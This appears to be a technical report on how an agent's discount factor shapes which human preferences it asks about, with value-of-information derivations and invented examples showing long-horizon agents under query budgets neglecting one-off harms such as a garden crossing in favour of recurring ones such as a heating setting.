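# How an agent's planning horizon skews which human preferences it learns

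## Agents that ask people what they want

Software that acts for a person seldom has a complete statement of what that person wants. Its designers can fill the gaps with guesses, or they can build an agent that assigns a probability to each possibility and asks the person a question when the answer would help. Every question (called a query in the literature) uses money, time or attention, so the agent needs a rule for choosing which to ask. It usually picks the question whose answer would most improve its plan. An agent that counts consequences ten years ahead will therefore rank its questions differently from one that counts them only until tomorrow evening, and the ranking determines which human preferences it learns.

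### Plans, rewards and horizons

The standard model for this kind of planning is the Markov decision process, which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state s, which for a household robot might record where it stands, how dirty the floor is and who is asleep, and it takes an action a. The rest of the model is short:

- The transition rule gives the chance of each next state s′: P(s′ | s, a). That chance depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means.
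- A policy lays down one action for every state: π(s) = a.
- The reward function scores each state by how much the person likes it: R(s).
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay: a reward t steps away has weight γ^t.
- The value of a policy is its expected discounted total: V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …].

The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is used as the planning horizon in steps. Marcus Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) also gives a second measure, the number of steps that hold half of the total weight. For γ = 0.95, the sum is 20 and the half-weight point falls after about 14 steps, so the agent plans about 10 to 20 steps ahead. If a step is a day, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about three months and γ = 0.999 gives one of nearly three years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)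 also lists alternatives to discounting, including tasks of fixed length, tasks that stop at a terminal state, and agents that maximise the average reward per step.

Changing only the discount factor γ can reverse an agent's choice. In a small example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent is at a fork where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The value of that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 but only 4.5 at γ = 0.1 or γ = 0.9. A very short-sighted agent discounts the gain heavily, and for a very far-sighted one the loss almost cancels the gain. Both take the left branch, while agents in between go right.

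### When the reward is unknown

To model uncertainty about a person's wishes, researchers write θ for one possible set of wishes and R(s; θ) for the corresponding reward function. The agent assigns a probability b(θ) to each set. When the person answers a question, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so b(θ | answer) is proportional to P(answer | θ) × b(θ). Suppose a robot starts with a 10 percent chance that afternoon noise bothers its owner, and owners report their feelings correctly nine times in ten. If the owner answers "yes, it bothers me", the chance rises to 50 percent. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir put an explicit prior of this sort on rewards for a machine that learned by watching a person act.

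If an agent cannot ask and only the reward is unknown, its best policy is the one that would be best for the average reward, as Cohn, Maxim and colleagues note in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights do not depend on which reward function is correct. Averaging the policy's value over the possible reward functions therefore gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. A 10 percent chance of a harm of size 10 then counts as much as a certain harm of size 1, and the agent may well go ahead despite the risk.

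### Assistance games

An assistance game models the person as a player alongside the machine. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game under that name. Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, but it treated the person as part of the environment rather than as a player. The 2016 definition consists of the states, a set of actions for each player, the transition rule, the possible θ, the shared reward function, a starting distribution and a discount factor.

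Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee as their motivating example. A robot that copied a person's desire for coffee would want coffee itself, when its task is to get coffee for the person. The person could help by showing it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for. Nobody has to program curiosity separately, because learning θ, the parameters of the person's preferences, raises the reward that both players share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best joint play can depend on only the current state and the robot's probabilities over θ. A question is therefore useful in the game only if it changes those probabilities and, through them, later actions.

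Solving such games exactly takes a lot of computation, and for years researchers studied them in worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a world with more than 10^400. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. It predicts the plan and the player's next moves, then searches ahead over its own options. With a simulated player, it built about 26 percent of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. This assistant learned from watching and from corrections, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect chat assistants trained in the same way to ask clarifying questions. They say the usual training, on human ratings of single replies, lacks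 an incentive to do so.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. In the long run, the person and machine get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely doubted equality in complexity theory holds.

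Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, exactly solve a narrower class of games in which one move by the person can settle what the goal is. In their example, a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. Placing a block sideways is the only good move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second. A robot that assumes the person is working as if alone therefore at most doubles its odds on the first shape when it sees that move. If it began with over two-thirds of its probability on the second shape, it will build the second even when the person wants the first, whatever the person does with the blocks. A robot that reads the move as a deliberate signal avoids this mistake.

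### What an answer is worth

Spoken answers are a more direct signal, but they have a price, and the agent has to set something against it. Decision theorists worked out what in the 1960s. The value of information is the expected value of the best plan with the answer in hand, minus the value of the best plan without it:

VoI = E_θ[max_π V(π, θ)] − max_π E_θ[V(π, θ)]

In the first term, the agent learns θ before picking the best policy for it, while in the second it must pick one policy for all values of θ. The agent should ask when the first term exceeds the second by more than the penalty for asking.

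In an example with invented numbers, a robot can vacuum in the afternoon or the evening. Evening is worth 0. Afternoon is worth 2 if the owner does not mind the noise, but the noise subtracts 10 if the owner does mind, for a total of −8. There is a 10 percent chance that the owner minds. If the robot does not ask, afternoon has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1, which is more than 0, so it vacuums then. If it asks and gets a full answer, it vacuums in the afternoon only when the owner does not mind, and the expected value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. The answer is therefore worth 0.8, which is the 10 percent chance that it changes the plan times the loss of 8 that the change avoids.

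| Chance that the owner minds | Best plan without asking | Value without asking | Value with the answer | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | afternoon | 1.90 | 1.98 | 0.08 |
| 10% | afternoon | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | either | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 30% | evening | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 60% | evening | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The answer is worth most when the two plans are tied. In the 10 percent case, it is worth 0.80 if the owner's replies are always right, but only 0.54 if they are right nine times in ten. If the noise harmed a sensitive owner by only 1 instead of 10, the robot would vacuum in the afternoon whatever the owner said, so the answer would be worth nothing, even though the robot would be just as unsure about the owner's feelings as before.

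*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves the two general facts behind this example for assistants that run on language models. The first is that, before any penalty for asking is subtracted, an answer never has negative value on average, as long as asking doesn't change the available actions or their worth, because the agent can always ignore the answer. The second is that an answer has no value if it could not change the agent's action.

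Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant simulates the likely replies to each candidate question and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a test with simulated users who had hidden preferences about cooking tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a version that asks whichever question reduces uncertainty most. On ambiguous factual questions, with a small model and the most generous limits on message length, that version asked about nine questions per conversation, compared with between five and six for the original, and its answers were slightly worse.

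Cohn and colleagues had built an early query method on the same principle, for a robot whose human operator cannot supervise it all the time. For each possible answer to each possible question, their method, Expected Myopic Gain, works out the new best policy and compares it with the old one. It judges both policies by the updated probabilities, because bad news lowers the value of every plan and a simple before-and-after comparison would count that as a loss. The method then averages the gains over the answers, subtracts a penalty for asking, and picks the question with the highest result if that result is positive.

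"Myopic" applies only to the learning. The calculation assumes that the agent asks one question and then follows the resulting policy forever, so it counts the benefit of an answer over the whole horizon. Cohn and colleagues prove that the choice of question is optimal under those conditions. When the agent may ask again, the method becomes greedy query selection, which picks the question that is worth most by itself without planning later ones.

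In a nine-square grid with unknown rewards, one greedily chosen question raised the agent's value by 1.23 on average, compared with 0.85 for a random question and 1.34 for the best single question in hindsight. Two greedy questions in a row raised it by 2.31, slightly more than the 2.13 from the best fixed pair, because the agent could choose the second question based on the first answer.

### Interim harm and lasting damage

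Suppose a robot is fitting out a flat. It drills all afternoon while a nurse who works nights tries to sleep next door. She loses a day's rest, but a week later her life is back to normal. This is interim harm, meaning harm that occurs before the agent reaches its steady state (the pattern of situations it settles into and keeps revisiting), then stops and leaves later options unchanged. The same robot clears a cupboard and throws away a box of letters from the owner's late mother. That takes a minute, but the owner misses the letters for years and cannot get them back. This is lasting damage, meaning harm that continues at every later step or closes off later options.

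Whether harm is interim or lasting doesn't depend on how long the act takes or how severe the harm is. Two weeks of drilling can be interim harm, and so can a night of severe pain from which a person fully recovers. But later consequences can make the harm lasting. If the noise keeps the nurse awake and she then makes a mistake at work and loses her job, the noise has done lasting damage.

Suppose the robot will go on to run the flat for years. It does not know how warm the owner likes the rooms or whether anyone next door sleeps by day. The temperature matters every day, while the drilling matters on only one afternoon, so a longer horizon makes it more valuable to ask about the temperature but no more valuable to ask about the neighbours. Asking about the letters also becomes more valuable, because their loss recurs. Does an agent built to seek oversight therefore ask too little about interim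 harm?

In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a score that includes the discount factor, and an agent that played perfectly would ask exactly as much as that score warrants. If a working agent asks too little, then either the discount factor misstates how much one bad afternoon matters to the people who live through it, or the agent, with its greedy rule and limited number of questions, falls short of perfect play.

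The experiments above do not settle the matter, because interim harm hardly affects their scores. In the Minecraft game, a wrong block loses a point and removing it earns the point back, so a temporary mess lowers the total only through discounting. In the game that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define, the user's unknown intent affects the score only through the final state, so the agent gains nothing by asking about harm that leaves no trace there. The grid of Cohn and colleagues includes squares that lower the score along the way, and their method asks about squares on the route, but the task ends at the goal, so there is no long steady state afterward that the agent could ask about instead.

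## How the horizon changes what a question is worth

A longer horizon favours the robot's question about room temperature over its question about the neighbours. We can see why by writing a policy's value as a sum over states instead of over time.

### Counting visits

The discounted visit count of a state s under a policy π is the expected number of visits to s, with each visit weighted by the discount for its date:

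d_π(s) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s)

The policy's value is the sum of these counts times the rewards:

V(π) = Σ_s d_π(s) R(s)

Each reward now appears once, and only the counts depend on timing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents planning in this form as a linear program in which the planner distributes discounted visits over states and actions so that the flow into each state matches the flow out. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that the counts add up to 1/(1 − γ) under every policy. A policy can therefore give one state more weight only by taking weight from others.

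Dewanto and Gallagher also restate an older result that makes the counts easier to picture. If a run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step, its expected undiscounted total reward equals the expected discounted total of a run that never ends. So d_π(s) is the expected number of visits to state s before the run ends, and γ = 0.999 corresponds to an average run of 1,000 steps.

A state the agent visits only once, at step t, has a count of γ^t, which is at most 1. A state it stays in from step 1 onward has a count of γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. Most states lie between these extremes, and each is either transient or recurrent. A transient state has a finite expected number of visits, and discounting can only reduce that number, so its count stays below a fixed limit however long the horizon. A recurrent state's count grows roughly in proportion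 to the horizon.

The same counts limit what an answer can be worth. The following bound is an original derivation. Suppose the agent is unsure only about the reward of one state s, and let d_max and d_min be the largest and smallest visit counts that any policy gives that state. Then

VoI ≤ (d_max − d_min) × ½ E|R(s) − E[R(s)]|

If the reward is higher than expected, the agent can collect the surplus at most d_max times. If it is lower, the agent still incurs the shortfall at least d_min times. The average surplus and the average shortfall are each half the mean deviation, which gives the bound.

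If a harm can happen only once, the bracket is at most 1, so the answer's worth has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the horizon. If the agent could either stay in a state permanently or avoid it entirely, the bracket is close to 1/(1 − γ).

When a state has the same visit count under every policy, learning its reward can't help the agent choose between policies, so a question about it is worth nothing. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) makes this point with the starting position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a robot that could collect four foods and has two routes that might be best. Both routes collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

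A question can be worthless even if its answer has a large effect on the outcome. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a candy-blending task in which the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend. An agent therefore loses no profit by not asking about that price.

### A garden and a setting

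The next example is also original, with invented numbers. At step 0, an agent can cross a garden or take a detour worth −2. There is a 10 percent chance that the people who use the garden mind the crossing. If they mind, crossing does harm of 10. Otherwise it does none. From step 1 onward, the agent runs a heating system on setting X or setting Y. Setting X is worth 0.5 per step. Setting Y is equally likely to be worth 0.02 more or 0.02 less per step.

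If the agent does not ask about the garden, it crosses, because an expected loss of 1 is better than a certain loss of 2. If it asks, it takes the detour only when people mind, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The answer is therefore worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, as in the vacuuming example. Everything happens at step 0, so the discount factor does not affect this value.

If the agent does not ask about the heating, X and Y look equally good. An answer gives it a 50% chance of earning an extra 0.02 per step, or 0.01 per step on average. The total discounted gain from step 1 onward is 0.01γ/(1 − γ).

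| γ | Horizon in steps | Garden answer | Setting answer | Garden × (1 − γ) | Setting × (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 9.99 | 0.0008 | 0.00999 |

The two answers are worth the same at a horizon of 81 steps (γ = 80/81, or about 0.988). If a step is a day, an agent that plans less than about 12 weeks ahead puts the garden first, and one that plans further ahead puts the heating first. The longer-horizon agent does so even though the harm in the garden equals 20 days of the heating system's whole benefit and the two heating settings differ by only 4 percent. In general, the order flips when the horizon, in steps, equals one plus the value of the one-off answer divided by the per-step value of the recurring one.

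*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) describes information as an asset that pays a dividend at every later step. Its example uses two slot machines, one with a known payout and one that pays either 1 every time or nothing, so a single pull reveals which. If the safe machine pays 0.5 and the other has a 10 percent chance of being good, trying the uncertain machine lowers the expected payout by 0.4, once. It also gives the player a 10 percent chance of earning an extra 0.5 on every later pull, an expected dividend of 0.05 per step. By the paper's rule, the trial is worthwhile when 0.05γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 0.4, which means for horizons longer than nine steps. In these terms, the setting answer pays a dividend of 0.01 at every step, while the garden answer makes a single payment of 0.8.

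The garden answer becomes worth more in absolute terms as the horizon grows. If the garden lies 50 steps ahead, its answer is worth 0.8γ^50 at step 0. That is 0.004 at γ = 0.9, 0.48 at γ = 0.99 and 0.76 at γ = 0.999, approaching a ceiling of 0.8.

The answer's value also depends on the crossing happening only once. If the agent crossed the same garden at every step, the answer would be worth 0.8/(1 − γ), because the harm would recur as the heating does.

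A more severe harm raises the value of asking about the garden only up to a limit. Write p for the chance of the harm, H for its size and c for the loss from taking the detour. While pH is below c, the agent would cross without asking, and the answer is worth p(H − c). Once pH is above c, the agent would take the detour without asking, so the answer helps only by sparing it an unnecessary detour and is worth (1 − p)c. With H = 1,000 in the example, that is 1.8, so the setting question still comes first at horizons beyond 181 steps.

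This ceiling is partly reassuring, because an agent that doesn't ask about a very severe harm will avoid it, as long as it has the probabilities right. It risks a harm without asking only when it expects the harm to be smaller than the loss from avoiding it, which here means less than 2 per crossing on average. In the original example, one in ten of these crossings still does harm of 10.

### A fixed price per question

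Whether the agent asks about the garden depends on what it sets against the answer's worth. The two questions do not compete unless something makes them, because the garden and the heating are separate decisions and knowing one answer does not change the worth of the other. Four arrangements give different results:

| Condition for asking | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question costs 0.5 | asks about garden | asks about garden | asks about garden |
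| The agent has one question in all | asks about garden | silent | silent |
| Worth × (1 − γ) must exceed 0.005 | asks about garden | asks about garden | silent |
| The answer takes one step to arrive | asks about garden | asks about garden | asks about garden |

With a fixed price of 0.5, the garden question leaves a surplus of 0.3 at every horizon, so the agent always asks it. Once the horizon exceeds 51 steps, the agent also asks the setting question, so a longer horizon adds a question without removing one. If the garden were 50 steps ahead and the agent had to decide at step 0 whether to ask about it, it would ask with the longer horizon of γ = 0.999 but not with γ = 0.99.

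Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a greedy rule of this kind for language-model assistants, with the same fixed penalty for each question. One of their tests mixes an animal-guessing game, where a correct guess is worth 1, with medical diagnosis, where a correct diagnosis is worth 10. A question whose answer raises the chance of being right by five percentage points is therefore worth 0.05 in the game and 0.5 in the diagnosis, so the same penalty can rule it out in the first and allow it in the second. Across their tests, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A longer horizon raises the stakes of recurring preferences in much the same way, but with a fixed penalty this doesn't make the other questions less worth asking.

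### One budget for all questions

If the agent may ask only one question, it picks the one worth more. At γ = 0.9 that is the garden question (0.80 against 0.09). At γ = 0.99 the setting question is worth slightly more (0.99 against 0.80), and at γ = 0.999 it is worth 12 times as much. When the agent asks the setting question, it crosses the garden without knowing whether anyone minds. This is the right choice by the agent's own score, since at γ = 0.999 asking about the garden instead would lower its expected value by 9.19.

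*UtilityBench* (2026) proves a result about a related problem, in which a language model may refuse only a limited number of questions that it could have answered. The limit has the same effect as a constant penalty for each unnecessary refusal, provided that the model may randomise in borderline cases. If a limit on questions to a person works the same way, the agent asks every question worth more than a common threshold, which adjusts until the number of questions fits the budget. Economists call this threshold a shadow price, meaning what one more unit of a limited resource would be worth.

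In an example made up for this report, the agent has ten independent settings to choose instead of one, and answers about them are worth 0.010, 0.009 and so on down to 0.001 per step. It can also ask the garden question, but it may ask only five questions in all. At γ = 0.9, the least valuable question it asks is worth 0.063 and the most valuable one it leaves out is worth 0.054, so the cutoff for asking a question is between these values. At γ = 0.99 the cutoff is between 0.59 and 0.69, and the agent still asks the garden question. At γ = 0.999 the cutoff is between 5.0 and 6.0, and the agent drops the garden question. The person's time is no scarcer and each answer takes no more effort than before, so the cutoff rises almost a hundredfold only because the alternatives are worth more.

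A larger budget delays the point at which the garden drops out:

| Questions allowed | Longest horizon at which the agent asks about the garden |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 steps |
| 3 | 101 steps |
| 5 | 134 steps |
| 10 | 801 steps |
| 11 | no limit |

Raising the budget from one question to five helps little, because the first few settings are worth almost the same. The problem disappears only when the budget covers every recurring question plus one more.

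The effect of a longer horizon therefore depends on how the designer sets the price of a question. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets out a planning model with discounted rewards and limits on cumulative costs. Each limit has its own shadow price, and the agent stays silent when an action's net value is zero or less. Designers can calibrate these prices to the limits. If they calibrate at a short horizon and then lengthen it without changing the price, this is the fixed-price case again, and the agent keeps asking about the garden. If they recalibrate to keep the number of questions the same, the price rises and the agent stops asking about the garden.

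One practical proposal for current assistants is to cap the number of questions they ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks in which simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a cap, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Caps of one to three questions reduced the burden on users by 36 to 73 percent, and the models kept 86 to 94 percent of the task reward they had earned without a cap. However, that reward is the benchmark's score for completing the task, so a model could fail to ask about a preference concerning something that happens during the task without losing any reward.

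Long horizons skew learning toward recurring preferences only in agents that rank questions by what the answers are worth. An assistant that asks whichever question most reduces its uncertainty, like the variant Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested, ignores the stakes. In the garden example, the answer about the heating setting resolves a 50-50 uncertainty and so provides one bit of information, while the answer about the garden provides only 0.47 bits. If this assistant could ask only one question, it would ask about the heating at every horizon, even if it would run the system for only two steps.

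### Worth as a share of the total

Researchers often multiply a policy's value by 1 − γ to keep it on the same scale as a single step's reward. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022), for example, defines the agent's goal this way. The change is harmless when the agent is only choosing between policies, because it shrinks all their values by the same factor. It is also harmless when the agent is choosing questions, if the price is multiplied by 1 − γ too. At γ = 0.999, a price of 0.5 becomes 0.0005, which is still less than the garden answer's value of 0.0008.

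A fixed cut-off on the rescaled values, by contrast, can rule out a question as the horizon grows. Suppose the agent asks only when the rescaled worth is above 0.005. The setting answer passes at all three horizons, because its rescaled worth is 0.01γ, which hardly changes. The garden answer's rescaled worth is 0.8(1 − γ), which falls below the cut-off once the horizon exceeds 160 steps. Beyond that, the agent doesn't ask about the garden, even if it has no other questions and the person has plenty of time to answer. On the original scale, the cut-off is 0.05 at γ = 0.9, 0.5 at γ = 0.99 and 5 at γ = 0.999.

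Any measure that divides an answer's worth by the total value of the plan has a similar effect, even if nobody writes 1 − γ into the program. In the garden example, the plan's total is about 4.3 at γ = 0.9 and 499 at γ = 0.999, so the garden answer's worth falls from 19 percent of the total to less than 0.2 percent. A designer who thought improvements under 1 percent were not worth a person's attention would rule out the garden question at the longer horizon.

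In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, an agent plans deliveries, staffing and similar operations while a person holds facts that are missing from the records. The benchmark uses a relative scale, scoring a workable plan by how far it falls short of the best one, as a fraction of the best plan's value. The value of a hidden fact, on the same scale, is the loss that even the safest plan can incur when the agent does not know whether the fact holds. Each task calls for one plan, so no long steady state dilutes the loss. A plan that breaks a hard constraint counts as a total loss. If "do not cross the garden" were such a constraint, it would keep its full weight whatever else was in the plan.

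Zhang and colleagues also set the penalty for a question relative to the value of the whole outcome. They score each session's outcome from 0 to 1 and, as an illustration, subtract 0.03 for each unit of the user's attention. A question uses one to three units, depending on how hard it is to read and how necessary it is, so it must raise the score by 0.03 to 0.09 to make up for the penalty. This may be reasonable for a single shopping session. If the same scale covered a year of service, the penalty would be 3 to 9 percent of the year's total value, and few questions about a single afternoon could improve the year's outcome that much.

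### Waiting for the answer

An agent that waits one step loses about one step's reward, whatever its horizon. Waiting postpones the agent's whole plan by one step, which multiplies the plan's value by γ, so the agent loses a share 1 − γ of that value. The plan's value is about 1/(1 − γ) times one step's reward, so the two factors cancel.

In the garden example, suppose the agent receives no reward during the step it spends waiting. If it crosses at once, its value is −1 + 0.5γ/(1 − γ). If it asks first, its value is γ × (−0.2 + 0.5γ/(1 − γ)). Asking is better by 1 − 0.7γ, which is 0.37 at γ = 0.9, 0.31 at γ = 0.99 and 0.30 at γ = 0.999, so the agent asks at all three horizons.

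A long-horizon agent can still choose not to ask if the reply is slow enough. With a two-step wait, asking is worse than not asking by 0.02 at γ = 0.9 and by about 0.2 at γ = 0.999. Asking is also worse with a one-step wait if the heating is worth 1 per step instead of 0.5, at any horizon above six steps. But an agent that plans 10 steps ahead doesn't ask in these cases either, so the long horizon is not the reason.

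How much an agent loses by waiting also depends on whether it has other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that can look for a missing fact in old records, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or work on other parts of the task. In one case, an agent with nothing else to do searches the records first, while an otherwise identical agent with one piece of unrelated work asks immediately and does that work while it waits. With the extra work, the chance that the person ends up answering a question rises from 50 to 75 percent.

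When several agents share one person, Wang and colleagues assume that the person answers at most one question per period, so answering one question delays the others. Suppose two stalled tasks incur penalties of 4 and 1 for each period of delay, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a penalty of 2. The best question to answer first can depend on the whole queue. In one example with two tasks, the person should answer task A's question before task B's. Adding a third task reverses that order, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records, leaving the person free for the third task.

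This kind of scarcity delays questions, whereas a cap on their total number stops the agent from asking some of them at all. If the answer about the heating comes late, the agent loses only a few steps' benefit, but an answer about the garden is useless once the agent has crossed it.

A long horizon by itself therefore lowers the value of the garden question only relative to questions about recurring preferences. The horizon stops the agent from asking the garden question only if the questions also share a budget, or if their value must pass a cut-off set relative to the plan's total. Either condition can be added to a design that otherwise applies a fixed penalty per question. The algorithm of Dong and colleagues, for instance, also limits the number of questions. With a penalty of 0.5 and a maximum of two questions, an agent in the garden example would ask both of its questions at γ = 0.999.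 With the ten settings, it would ask both about the heating.

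## How published query rules weigh one-off and recurring rewards

Most published rules for choosing questions about rewards use the agent's uncertainty about a reward instead of computing the exact value of information. Some multiply that uncertainty by a measure of how often the agent will collect the reward, while others ignore how often the agent will collect it. This choice determines how strongly a longer horizon tilts the agent toward asking about recurring rewards. In the garden example, where the crossing happens once and the heating runs forever, some rules switch to the heating question at 81 steps and others never do.

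### Gaps weighted by visits

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give the agent no probabilities, only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. The agent follows the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall against the best policy for the true rewards. Its questions have the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the bounds, so each answer halves the gap. Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing the state s and action a to ask about:

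- Halve largest gap: ask where the gap Δ(s, a) between the bounds is largest.
- Current solution: ask where max{f(s, a)Δ(s, a), g(s, a)Δ(s, a)} is largest.

Here f is the discounted visit count under the agent's current policy, and g is the count under the rival policy that gives the current policy its largest regret. The discount factor has no effect on the "halve largest gap" rule. Under the "current solution" rule, the weight of a recurring reward grows in proportion to the horizon.

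In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each and γ = 0.95, the "current solution" rule reduced maximum regret to zero with fewer than 100 questions on average. The agent asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few, and at the end the gaps still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. "Halve largest gap" narrowed them to 15.6 percent but reduced regret more slowly. In a second test, which divided computing resources between two servers, the agent using "current solution" asked about only 12 percent of the 900 combinations of state and action, and regret was almost zero after 200 questions. Both tests measure success by discounted total reward, so a harm the agent does once and never asks about hardly affects the result.

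Suppose the agent in the garden example knows only that the harm is between 0 and 10, and that setting Y is worth up to 0.02 more or less per step than setting X. The gaps are then 10 and 0.04. Under "halve largest gap", the agent asks eight questions about the garden before it asks any about the heating, whatever the horizon. It asks all eight even if the first answer shows that the harm exceeds 5, although by then the agent knows the detour is better, because the detour loses only 2.

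If the policies the agent examines include crossing and running setting Y throughout, "current solution" gives the garden a weight of 10 and the heating a weight of 0.04γ/(1 − γ). It therefore ranks the heating first at horizons beyond 251 steps. The value of information ranks the heating first beyond 81 steps, because it accounts for the harm's probability being only 10 percent, which the width of a gap does not reflect.

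### Paying to see a reward

Krueger and colleagues study an agent that repeats a task over many episodes and sees a reward only if it pays a query cost c. Rewards are noisy, so the agent may need to observe the same one several times. Their rule sets the number of queries for each state and action:

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI(s, a) / c

E is the number of episodes left, k adjusts how readily the agent queries, and VOI is the expected gain per episode from knowing the reward. There are two estimates of this gain. One compares the current agent with an agent that also knows this reward. The other measures how much an agent that knows everything else would lose by not knowing this reward. A state that every policy visits equally often has a VOI of zero, so the agent never queries it.

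The formula contains two horizons, the number of episodes left and the length of each episode, which γ sets. Suppose each episode begins with a garden crossing and continues with the heating, and let k = 1 and c = 10. With 100 episodes left and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 8 queries for the garden and 0.9 for the heating. With 1,000 episodes left, it gives 80 and 9. Adding episodes does not put the garden at a disadvantage, because the crossing recurs in every episode. Longer episodes favor the heating. At γ = 0.999 with 100 episodes left, the heating gets about 100 queries, while the garden still gets 8 because c is fixed. If the garden appears only in the first episode, however, the factor E overstates the value of asking about it.

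Krueger and colleagues tested the rule over 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10. The "long-Y" environment is a corridor that forks at the end, and only the two states past the fork are worth querying. The value-of-information rules did best there because they made no queries in the corridor. They did worse in a ten-state chain with a reward only at the far end, where they collected more reward than an agent that used simulation to choose a single number of queries for all states, but their extra queries cost more than the extra reward. Results in a small grid were similar. Krueger and colleagues describe the experiments as limited in scope.

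Agents using the value-of-information rules also asked relatively few questions in the early episodes. The rules estimated the value of a question from one sampled environment at a time, and in many samples knowing the reward made no difference. A late question about the heating still improves every remaining step, but by the time the agent asks a late question about the garden, it has already crossed the garden many times. In this setting, the agent can observe only the reward of the action it is taking, so it has to cross the garden even to ask about it for the first time.

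### When the horizon counts twice

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that chooses questions by comparing whole policies. The agent draws several reward functions from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each, a technique called Thompson sampling. It picks the two of these policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that should reduce this uncertainty most.

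If the beliefs are Gaussian, the agent can measure the uncertainty by a variance:

Var[G(π₁) − G(π₂)] = vᵀΣv

G is a policy's total discounted reward, v lists the differences between the two policies' discounted visit counts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the agent's beliefs about the rewards. The next step is an original derivation. If the beliefs about different states are independent, the variance is the sum of v(s)²σ(s)² over all states, where σ(s)² is the variance of the belief about state s. An exact answer about one state removes that state's term, so the weight of the question is

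w(s) = v(s)²σ(s)²

An unavoidable state has v(s) = 0 and gets no weight. A state that the agent can visit at most once has a weight of at most σ(s)², however long the horizon. If one policy stays in a state forever and the other avoids it, the weight is about σ(s)²/(1 − γ)², so making the horizon ten times as long multiplies the weight by about a hundred.

We can apply this to the garden example by replacing the beliefs with independent Gaussian ones that have the same variances, which are 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 for the garden and 0.02² = 0.0004 for setting Y. One policy crosses the garden and runs setting X, and the other takes the detour and runs setting Y.

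| γ | Garden weight | Heating weight | Heating ÷ garden under this rule | Heating ÷ garden by value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 3.9 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| 0.999 | 9 | 399 | 44 | 12 |
| 0.9999 | 9 | 39,992 | 4,444 | 125 |

The heating ranks first at horizons longer than 151 steps. This threshold is higher than under the value of information because squaring also magnifies a rare but large harm. But once the heating is ahead, its lead grows with the square of the horizon.

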